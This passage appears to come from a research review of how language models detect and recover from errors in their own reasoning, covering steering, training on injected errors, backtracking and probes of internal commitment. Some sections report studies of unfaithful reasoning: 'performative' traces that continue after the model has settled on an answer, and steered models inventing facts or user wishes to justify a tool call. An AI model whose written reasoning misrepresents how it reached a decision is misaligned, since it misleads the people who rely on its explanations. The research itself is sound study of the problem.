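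Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The method, called steering, has three steps:

1. Record the model's internal state at the last token of each error, in both conditions.
2. Subtract the average state for errors in the user's message from the average state for errors in the model's reply. Tsui calls the result the conversational-role direction.
3. While the model processes an error in its own reply, subtract a multiple of this direction from its state, which moves it towards the state it would have if the user had written the error.

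At the strongest setting, steering raised Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 31.4%, and Qwen's from 19.0% to 60.8%. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect on either. A direction computed from the GSM8K errors also worked on the harder set, so it isn't specific to one kind of problem.

This shows that conversational role affects correction in these two models but doesn't fully explain it. Steering closed a little under half of Llama's gap between the two conditions and about three fifths of Qwen's. Appending "Wait" to the error also prompts corrections, but it barely moves the model along this direction.

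### Taking back an answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract their own wrong answers, meaning that they immediately say the answer was wrong. They asked models for things like a politician born in New York City, and kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it in reply to separate questions. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but correctly say Chicago when asked where she was born. The researchers then put the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

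The three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, had 7 or 8 billion parameters and no reasoning training. They retracted between 11% and 26% of wrong answers to questions like this one, and between 1.5% and 15% on a second set about the children of celebrities. The answers they retracted were usually wrong.

On the first set, Llama stopped writing straight after its answer 74% of the time. When Yang and Jia forced it to continue by adding the word "is" after the answer, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. The added word made no difference on the celebrity questions. Some errors therefore go uncorrected only because the model stops writing, which supports the concern about Self-Correction Bench.

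To explain the rest, Yang and Jia trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on unrelated trivia questions. They interpret its output as the model's momentary belief in its answer. On their own questions, the probe predicted poorly whether an answer was correct, but much better whether the model would retract it. This suggests that the models did not detect the errors they left unretracted. When they answered, their internal states mostly resembled those for correct answers, even though they could produce the contradicting fact when asked.

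Steering the models towards "incorrect" made them retract more than 70% of all answers, and steering them towards "correct" nearly eliminated retractions. But steering towards "incorrect" did not make them better at telling wrong answers from right ones. With "is" added, Llama retracted 97% of its wrong answers, but only about half of the answers it retracted were wrong, as we would expect if it retracted nearly everything. This steering would raise both r and s in the formula for the net effect of a review.

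Fine-tuning did better because it taught the model to distinguish the two cases. Afterwards, Llama retracted 85% of its wrong answers on the first set, and 78% of its retractions were justified. Yang and Jia tested this on questions similar to the training questions, so the improvement may not carry over to errors in long reasoning.

### The check on natural errors

Tsui measured the 64.5% blind spot on errors that the tested models had not made. Tsui also showed each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters its own uncorrected errors, mostly from ProcessBench, in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

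The table compares this with how two of the models did on the other sets, again with the error in the user's message.

| Error in the user's message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Planted in a GSM8K solution | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Made by another model on a harder problem | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| Made by the same model, from ProcessBench | 9.9% | 6.4% |

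Difficulty explains some of the drop, because a model's own errors come from problems it tends to get wrong. But even without the Olympiad-level problems, the three models corrected only 10.5% to 12.5% of their ProcessBench errors. The check also leaves out natural errors that a model caught while writing. This probably matters little for these models, which seldom correct themselves, but would matter a lot for a reasoning model.

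For models like these, the recovery rate from planted errors is a poor predictor of how often they would recover from their own mistakes. If Llama-3.1-8B responded to errors in its own replies exactly as it does to errors in a user's message, it would fix about 65% of the planted GSM8K errors but only about 10% of its own errors from ProcessBench. It would have to get better at mathematics to fix most of the remaining ProcessBench errors.

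## Prompts, restarts and training meant to improve recovery

A model that mistakenly writes "The cafeteria starts with 28 apples" and never corrects it might be failing for any of three reasons, each of which would call for a different remedy. It might be able to correct the number but not try. It might be unable to spot or repair the error. Or it might solve the problem easily in a fresh attempt, but keep returning to 28 when that number is already in its prefix.

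| Explanation | Should help most | Should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Unused skill | A cue to reconsider that adds no information | Teaching the model more mathematics |
| Missing skill | Training that carries over to the model's own errors | A cue to reconsider |
| Error in the prefix | Deleting the error | Pointing out the error but leaving it in place |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and the balance may differ between models.

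### A cue to reconsider

The simplest cue is the word "Wait", placed directly after the error. Tsui tested it on the 14 non-reasoning models in Self-Correction Bench, and it cut their average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows average accuracy over the three sets of errors when the error is in the model's own reply.

| Non-reasoning model | No cue | With "Wait" | Related reasoning model, no cue |
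|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

In five of the six pairs, a single word brought the non-reasoning model to within about two points of the reasoning model or slightly above it. One word can't teach a model arithmetic, so these models must already have been able to fix most of the errors.

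Some of the effect may come from "Wait" preventing the model from ending its reply, rather than from the doubt it expresses. Yang and Jia more than doubled Llama's retractions on one set of questions just by adding "is". Without a neutral word for comparison, the two effects can't be separated here. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the test could not show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct answer.

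The same word, "Wait", generally helped reasoning models much less. Von Recum and colleagues added it after their planted changes to the logic problems and measured recovery in the same way as before. It raised recovery by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points after a wrong step, depending on the position, and by 0.4 to 1.1 points after a false fact. It helped much more after unrelated reasoning, adding 20.5 points early in the trace and almost 7 near the end.

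The small gains are weak evidence about whether the cue works, because most of these models already recovered from wrong steps nearly every time. A model that recovers on 98% of problems can gain at most 2 points. Averaged over all seven changes at the earliest position, EXAONE-Deep-32B gained 10.9 points and QwQ-32B gained 0.3. EXAONE had more room to improve because unrelated text had disrupted it particularly badly.

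In the same experiment, adding "Wait" after a *correct* step from another model changed recovery by only −0.04 to +0.57 points, so a needless check did little harm to accuracy on problems these models could solve. After a paraphrase, it added 3.0 points at the earliest position and only 0.2 at the latest. If paraphrasing hurts recovery by removing expressions of doubt, one might expect "Wait" to help more, although a single "Wait" doesn't restore the style of a whole trace.

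Yang and colleagues tested a longer cue, "But wait, let me think again", in cases where accuracy had plenty of room to improve. When the reasoning opened with a complete wrong solution, or with a complete solution to a slightly altered question, the cue raised the accuracy of distilled R1 models by 15 to 34 points. Even then, their accuracy was at most about half of what it was when they started from scratch. With the other openings, the cue raised accuracy by only 2 to 13 points.

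| | Tsui | Von Recum and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Non-reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Text before the cue | A wrong answer or short solution | A mostly correct trace with one change | A complete wrong trace |
| Recovery without the cue | Usually low | Usually near the maximum | Low |
| Effect of the cue | Removes 89.3% of the blind spot | Under 1 point after a wrong step | 15 to 34 points |
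| Compared with | The same error in a user's message | The same change without the cue | A fresh start |

The last row matters when comparing 89.3% with "about half". On hard problems, a model could eliminate its blind spot and still get most answers wrong. Yang and colleagues used a stricter standard, the model's accuracy when no error is present.

Model type probably explains much of the rest. Reasoning models already write "wait" without being prompted, and nearly every failed trace that Yang and colleagues read contained at least one such check, so another cue adds little. The unused-skill explanation is therefore largely right for non-reasoning models facing short errors, which also fits Tsui's success in fine-tuning on traces that were mostly not about mathematics. It does not explain why reasoning models fail after pages of wrong reasoning, since they have usually written "wait" several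 times by then.

### Training on artificial errors

A model that can't correct its own errors might learn to if it is shown many examples of errors and corrections. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested this with three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku.

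The researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy saw only correct worked solutions. The other saw correct solutions 80% of the time, and in the remaining 20% they replaced between one and four steps with a sequence like this:

1. a wrong step, such as "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252"
2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the correct step, ending in 96252

The training objective excluded the wrong step, but the step stayed in the model's input. The model therefore learned to write what came after the error without learning to produce the error.

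The second copy outscored the first by less than 5 points on multiplication, if at all. On Sudoku, the Qwen and Llama models gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error and had the second copy continue them. Some of the errors were artificial, and others were made naturally by the first copy, which had learned the task only from correct solutions.

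| Model and task | Artificial errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The artificial errors could look exactly like natural ones. For multiplication, the researchers took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in the solution. For 95% to 99% of the natural errors, at least one artificial error matched digit for digit.

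A more likely explanation is that natural errors occur on steps the model calculates incorrectly. The researchers placed artificial errors at random, so most fell on steps the model could do correctly. When one of those steps contains a wrong sum, the model's own calculation gives a different number, which makes the error easy to detect. If the model checks a natural error by repeating the calculation, it will probably get the same wrong number and miss the error.

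The results on repair fit this. Qwen recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, so it wrote a correct step about half the times it announced a mistake. Sometimes it announced a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. The paper describes this as almost universal among unrepaired errors, but its figures for Qwen on multiplication imply a share of at most about 40%. Random sampling, which might have produced a different answer, made little difference to correction rates.

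The researchers added Sudoku because checking a move there is easier than finding one. Recognition still collapsed, which suggests that the difficulty of checking isn't the main obstacle. But their definition of an error may exaggerate the collapse, because they counted any move into a cell with more than one possible digit as a mistake, even if it was a lucky guess that broke no rule.

Most of the errors in this test came from the first copies, which were closely related to the tested models, rather than from the tested models themselves. The tested models were also very small. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn to announce and fix errors without learning to detect the ones that it, or a closely related model, is likely to make.

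### Training on the model's own attempts

One way to avoid this mismatch is to train the model on errors it currently makes. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a model answer a problem and then try again, and trains it on these attempts with reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), Kumar and colleagues found that imitating ready-made corrections works badly because the mistakes in the training data stop resembling the model's own. In the Sudoku and multiplication results, however, the mismatch persisted even when the wrong steps were identical.

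SCoRe teaches a second attempt, made after the first answer is complete. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* aims at correction in the middle of a solution. Its training has two stages. In the first, which uses an existing method called Step-DPO, the model sees a correct partial solution and learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. In the second, the partial solution already ends in a wrong step, and the model learns to prefer a correction to a continuation that builds on the error. For the cafeteria problem:

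- **Partial solution:** The cafeteria starts with 28 apples.
- **Preferred:** There is a mistake. The cafeteria starts with 23 apples.
- **Rejected:** 28 − 20 = 8.

The second stage adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β [log(P(fix) / P₀(fix)) − log(P(build on it) / P₀(build on it))])

P is the probability the model now assigns to a continuation, and P₀ is the probability a frozen reference copy assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the fix becomes more probable relative to the continuation that builds on the error.

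The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but the model learns from a fixed set of 8,416 such comparisons rather than from its own latest attempts, as in SCoRe. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first row is an average of the paper's results for the individual models.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO only | 0.90 | 0.31 |
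| Both stages | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| Both stages, with GPT-4o's explanations of the errors | 1.36 | 0.87 |

Most of the gain on MATH, a set of competition problems, came from learning to take better steps in the first place. Without the explanations, learning to correct errors added only 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K. It added about 2.5 points on 272 university-level science problems, which is only about seven problems per model.

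### Starting from failed attempts

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained a model to continue from the beginnings of its own failures. They were trying to solve a different problem, which is that reinforcement learning stops working once a model finds its training problems easy. In the method they used as a starting point, the model tries each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score:

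score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all attempts at a problem are correct, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all sixteen attempts right 44% of the time.

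Kim and colleagues sampled 128 attempts from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 at each of 7,500 MATH training problems and picked out 2,147 problems that the model had solved between 121 and 127 times. They took one of the rare failures on each, cut it off partway, and trained the model to continue from there. They chose each cut so that about half of the continuations would succeed, which gives the most varied rewards. They rewarded the model for reaching the right answer by any route and never showed it a correction.

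Training with the failed beginnings raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without them raised it to 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty raised it to 44.0%.

They then tested recovery on 131 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of one of its own wrong attempts. Accuracy fell for every model as the wrong prefix grew longer, but more slowly for the models trained on failed beginnings. The table shows accuracy at the 30% mark and the results of a second test that used correct attempts.

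| Model | No prefix | First 30% of a wrong attempt | First 30% of a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same easy problems, no failed beginnings | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed beginnings, cut for 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed beginnings, always cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

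The original model lost 12.0 points when given a wrong prefix, while the last model lost only 3.3. The model trained on new problems was about as accurate overall as the last two, but it lost 16.9 points, more than the original. Getting better at mathematics did not make it better at recovering, which suggests that recovery is partly a separate skill and that models can learn it through training.

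But the models trained on failed beginnings seem mainly to have learned to rely less on whatever they had already written. If they had learned to tell good reasoning from bad, they would have kept the full benefit of a *correct* prefix. Instead, they gained about 12 points from one rather than 20, as the last column shows. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off. Yet if correct and wrong prefixes were equally common, the last model would average 57.4% and the original 54.3%, and most of that 3.1-point advantage was there without any prefix, when the last model was already 2.6 points better.

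The wrong prefixes also differed between models, because each model's prefixes came from its own failed attempts. A model that recovers well from early errors will fail mostly because of later ones, so the first 30% of each failed attempt may do less damage. Giving every model the same wrong prefixes would remove this problem.

Kim and colleagues used a model as small as those in the experiment with artificial errors, but their model could already backtrack, and they used natural errors and long traces. Any of these differences might explain their better result, so the two experiments do not show that reinforcement learning succeeds where imitation fails.

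### Deleting the failed branch

The remaining explanation is that a wrong step does harm simply by staying in the context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) supports this with its finding that wrong drafts in the context led reasoning models towards errors with a similar structure, even when the models received explicit signals that the drafts were wrong. Fine-tuning and cleaning up the context each helped, but neither restored the accuracy the models had with no draft. The explanation also fits Ding's experiment, where statements still had an influence after they were corrected, and Chen and colleagues' finding that restarting a trace before its wrong commitment raised the success rate.

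In *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), the model itself controls when steps are deleted from its context. At each turn, it writes a numbered step, gives its final answer, or outputs a request to return to an earlier step, with a reason. After such a request, a program outside the model removes the steps that followed the earlier one.

Beresnev and colleagues describe three ways to handle the abandoned branch:

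- **Reset:** delete it and leave nothing behind.
- **Traced:** delete it and insert a short note with the reason for going back, the first step of the abandoned branch and the step that finally failed.
- **Preserve:** keep the request to go back in the context.

To create training examples, the researchers let the model explore and used an exact checker to find the branches that broke a rule or hit a dead end. They trained it to backtrack from those branches. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty, models trained with notes solved noticeably more than models trained with a plain reset.

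The reset removed the error but did worse than the note, so the error's presence was not the whole problem. A reset restores the exact prefix that preceded the mistake, so the model gives every possible next step the same probability as before. If it chose the bad branch 80% of the time, it will choose it again 80% of the time. The note changes the prefix, which can make other steps more likely.

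This is weaker evidence than a direct test would be. Training with notes included extra examples of how to continue after a failure, and these may have helped by themselves. Beresnev and colleagues also report no scores for the preserve option, and even those would not show the effect of keeping the full wrong branch in the context. The experiment therefore suggests that a short note is better than no record at all, but it doesn't show how much harm the deleted text would have done.

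The full method, with notes, did much better than training only on correct solutions. The graph task used Qwen3-0.6B, and the other tasks used Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Rearranging stacks of blocks | 29.4% | 50.4% |

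In the graph task, the model sees only the moves available from its current position and has to go back when it reaches a dead end. The gain on this task is very large. But a dead end is obvious when the model reaches it, much like an error message from a program, so the model doesn't have to find a mistake in its own reasoning.

Going back explains much less of the gain in the block task. Across three runs, 25.2% of all tasks were solved only by the model trained on failed branches, and it went back in only a little over a tenth of those successes. Most of the improvement must have another source, perhaps the larger and more varied set of training examples.

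### False alarms, lost work and longer traces

A model can correct itself more often without being more accurate. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* compares its method with two earlier ones, LEMMA and S²R, on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Wrong steps flagged | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.4% | 86.2% |
| LEMMA | 49.9% | 48.5% | 83.3% |
| S²R | 54.6% | 48.7% | 84.4% |
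| Both stages | 33.2% | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| Both stages, with explanations | 35.9% | 51.7% | 87.1% |

The two methods that flagged the most wrong steps left the model worse than it was before any training. A likely reason is that the model also "corrected" steps that were already right. In one example, 11 players must each pass a ball to each of the others three times, which takes 330 passes. The model trained with LEMMA first gets 165, then works out the correct 330, writes "Wait a second", and returns to 165. The training may also have damaged the model's ordinary reasoning, and the table can't show how much each problem contributed to the decline.

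Beresnev and colleagues found a similar tension. When they tripled the training on failed branches in Sudoku, the models chose better places to go back to but usually solved fewer puzzles. A model that goes back too far loses correct steps, and one that doesn't go back far enough keeps the error. The model went back to exactly the last correct step in 47.7% of its attempts in the graph task and in 14.4% in the block task.

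Deleted steps also take time to write, even though they no longer appear in the context. In the graph task, the trained model used 11 actions on average, while the reference solutions needed five. A model trained on correct solutions alone took 24 actions and nearly always failed.

Most of the extra computation in Kim and colleagues' work came before training. Finding enough rare failures took 960,000 sampled attempts, and choosing the best place to cut each one took many more. Cutting every failure at the halfway point avoided the second round of sampling and gave almost the same average accuracy on the five benchmarks, 44.3% compared with 44.5%.

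## When a model settles on an answer: evidence from its internal states

A reasoning model that writes "wait" and checks its work may still be undecided or may have settled on an answer a page earlier, and the text can look the same either way. Researchers have two main ways to tell which answer a model favours partway through a trace.

### Forced answers and probes

One way to study when a model settles on an answer is to force it to answer early. The experimenter cuts off the reasoning trace, marks the reasoning as finished, adds words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but it may not have settled on that answer.

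Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, forced answers from the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 and Qwen3-8B, using two wordings at the same points in the same traces. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. So many early forced answers are probably guesses the model makes only because it has to write something.

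Forcing an early answer can also make a model look further from the answer than it is. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces after the first 10%. Forced answers were correct on 34% of problems, but when the model could continue reasoning, it was right in at least six of eight attempts on 70% of problems. They conclude that models have the answer before they can state it, but a simpler explanation is that the model works out the answer during the continuation. When Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the prefix with random tokens, the success rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points, so the model evidently relied little on the prefix.

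The other way is to train a probe on the model's activations. The training label, which might be the model's eventual answer or whether that answer is correct, determines what the probe measures. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label. Testing whether the model uses that information requires a further experiment that changes the activations.

### The commitment point

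The commitment point is the first point in a trace after which the model's favoured answer no longer changes. Suppose we measure the probability of two answers in two attempts at the cafeteria problem, both of which open with 28 apples instead of 23:

| Share of trace written | Attempt A: 9 | Attempt A: 14 | Attempt B: 9 | Attempt B: 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
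| 40% | 15% | 80% | 15% | 80% |
| 60% | 10% | 88% | 10% | 88% |
| 80% | 6% | 92% | 85% | 12% |
| 100% | 2% | 97% | 98% | 1% |

Attempt A's commitment point is the 20% mark, where 14, the wrong answer, becomes the leading answer and remains so. Attempt B's is the 80% mark, after the model has reread the question. The two attempts have identical numbers up to the 60% mark, so nobody could have told from those numbers that A had settled and B hadn't.

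Changes like the one in attempt B are common. Mo and colleagues forced an answer every 64 tokens in 1,500 traces that the distilled R1 model wrote for MATH problems. In 736 of them, the model repeatedly gave an answer that it later abandoned, and 84% of those traces ended correctly. Many of the abandoned answers were only placeholders, so the 84% isn't a recovery rate. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on a wrong value, and judged that the model had settled on that value in only a quarter of them.

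Models can settle on wrong answers, as Pan and colleagues found with image questions. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short yes-or-no tasks and counted it as committed once its eventual answer had at least 88% of the probability and remained the more likely answer until the text revealed it. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. In one task, it got 10 of 64 questions wrong and had committed in advance to eight of those wrong answers.

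The timing of stable correct answers varies with the task. On MATH-500, *Settle* (2026) found that 84% to 88% of traces from three models reached a correct answer that held at every later check. They typically reached it between a fifth and a third of the way through the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a similar test to arithmetic and found that stable correct answers came late.

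### A sharp boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that produces the largest single rise in the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and the favoured answer rarely changed afterwards. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model, falling 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in Gemma and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

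In some traces, the model gave a different answer with high confidence before the boundary and later dropped it. These traces were more than twice as long as the others. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same intermediate answers, so these answers probably come more from the problem itself, such as a partial result that looks final, than from random slips.

After the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often kept hedging and rechecking. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they took the model's traces for AIME problems, changed some of the numbers by up to 5, and forced the model to answer.

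| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased toward their conclusion. When they changed the later text, the model could still use the intact reasoning before the boundary, but when they changed the earlier text, they also removed everything after it. Altering half the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, so the effect of that text was not negligible.

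Scalena and colleagues also selected only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, which excludes most traces that end wrongly. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model's own later checks can still change its answer once it has settled on a wrong one.

### Answers that the text has not yet revealed

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what probes and readers could learn from a partial reasoning trace. They trained probes on the internal activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. They also made the models answer partway through their reasoning, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash read the partial trace and judge whether the trace had indicated an answer yet.

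On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text revealed the answer only later. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For R1, they improved at almost the same rate, but for gpt-oss-120b a gap remained, about half as large as on MMLU-Redux.

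In one example, R1 had to choose one of four explanations of the term "New World Order". A probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before the model had written anything, yet R1 then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. However, a person who is fairly sure of an answer may also check the alternatives, and a reward for correct final answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence early, so the repeated checking may not be the pretence that the term suggests.

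Another of their examples looks much more like recovery from an early error. Asked about the output of a line of Python 3, R1 first favoured an answer based on Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions in its trace, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer, so the written correction matched an internal one.

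### Backtracking and internal confidence

Boppana and colleagues report that backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. If so, a written change of mind would be good evidence that the model's internal belief had shifted. They tested this on 522 of R1's MMLU responses, 215 of which they classed as highly confident because the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout.

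| Events per 100 steps | Highly confident responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The association is evidence against the idea that expressions of doubt are merely a habit of style. But "almost exclusively" is too strong, because if the two groups' responses were equally long, nearly a quarter of these events would come from responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%. Question difficulty may explain some of the association, since a hard question could both lower confidence and prompt more checking.

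It is less clear whether models backtrack at the moment their favoured answer changes. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's output as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the written events tended to come before the shifts. The results also depended on how many steps the window covered. Backtracking is therefore a reasonable sign that a model was unsure about a question, but a particular "wait" doesn't show that its answer changed at that point.

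### Internal commitment across nine models

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used a logit lens, which passes a state from one of the model's layers directly through the final output step to get a probability for each possible token. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and compared this with whether it had appeared in the text yet.

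The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and benchmark. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal measure hardly moved while the model kept writing. The study interprets these steps as text written after the model has committed to an answer. Replacing them with other text left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more, so many of them probably do contribute little. It is less certain that they came after an early commitment. The study separately tested whether the model had settled on an answer at least two steps before the text gave it, and 85% of these steps occurred without a positive result on that test.

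A more serious problem for research on errors is that the study tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect an early commitment to a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer is 9 apples, but a model settles on 14 in its first line and never mentions 9. Every step counts as agreement between the model's internal states and its text, because the model neither commits to 9 internally nor writes it.

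### Decisions before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that some decisions can be predicted before a model starts reasoning. They studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a software tool in response to a request. Probes predicted the decision very well from the activations just before the first reasoning token. These early predictions matched the probes' predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning could still have changed a fair number of decisions.

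The researchers then steered the models by adding a direction computed from those early activations. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play the song, but when steered it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two judge models gave the same label to 58 of Qwen's reversals towards using a tool, and in 53 of these the reasoning contained invented facts or user wishes that justified the call.

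This is good evidence that a trace can rationalise a decision that had another cause, but weaker evidence that models decide before they think. The researchers applied the steering throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so the reversals don't show that the initial state alone fixed the decision. The prompt also often makes clear whether any tool fits the request, and a probe could learn to detect that. Choosing a tool is also very different from solving a competition problem, whose answer may not exist anywhere in the model until it works through the problem.

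### Signs of error in hidden states

A model's internal states might also show signs that its reasoning has gone wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a finished trace had reached a wrong answer. They measured its performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

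For Qwen2.5-3B, a non-reasoning model, the probe scored 0.95 on 200 new MATH problems. The model's stated confidence scored only 0.67 on the same scale. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. Probes for the four other models tested on new problems scored lower, from 0.72 to 0.85, with the highest of these scores coming from the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1.

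Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally but express confidence in them. They tried to use the signal to improve the answers of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in four ways:

- Steering away from the "error" direction gained at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting cost the smaller model 6.
- Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% accuracy for the smaller model and 70% for the larger. Random choice gave 56% and 72%, and a majority vote gave 75% for both.
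- Asking for a second attempt every time lowered accuracy by 3 points. Retrying only when the first answer was actually wrong gained 1 point.
- Activation patching, which Ding used on garden-path sentences, did the most damage. Blending in equal parts of the states from a correct trace reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They describe the signal as diagnostic rather than causal. The patching result is poor evidence for this because the patched model produced incoherent text and would have failed whether or not the signal mattered. In a milder intervention, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Judging by the percentages, though, this was probably a gain of only two problems in a sample of about 15.

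A probe that can tell a wrong trace from a correct one 95% of the time should be very good at picking a correct attempt out of 12. This one failed, possibly because it had mainly learned which problems the model gets wrong, which would not help it choose between attempts at the same problem.

### Error or difficulty

A probe that can tell only easy problems from hard ones can still predict which traces are wrong, even though it detects nothing about how any particular attempt is going. If half the traces are on easy problems, where 10% fail, and half are on hard problems, where 70% fail, a random wrong trace has an 87.5% chance of being on a hard problem, and a random correct one has a 75% chance of being on an easy problem. Counting ties as half, the probe's AUROC is 0.81.

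Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the general point with a formula:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of wrong–correct pairs in which both traces come from the same problem. The test that gave 0.95 used one trace per problem, so λ was zero and the score reflected only comparisons between different problems. Hidden states carry information about difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that simple probes on reasoning models explained 22% to 37% of the variation in the difficulty of programming problems.

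Bulut used problem difficulty alone to predict whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces was correct. The predictions, based only on the results of other attempts at the same problem, scored 0.873.

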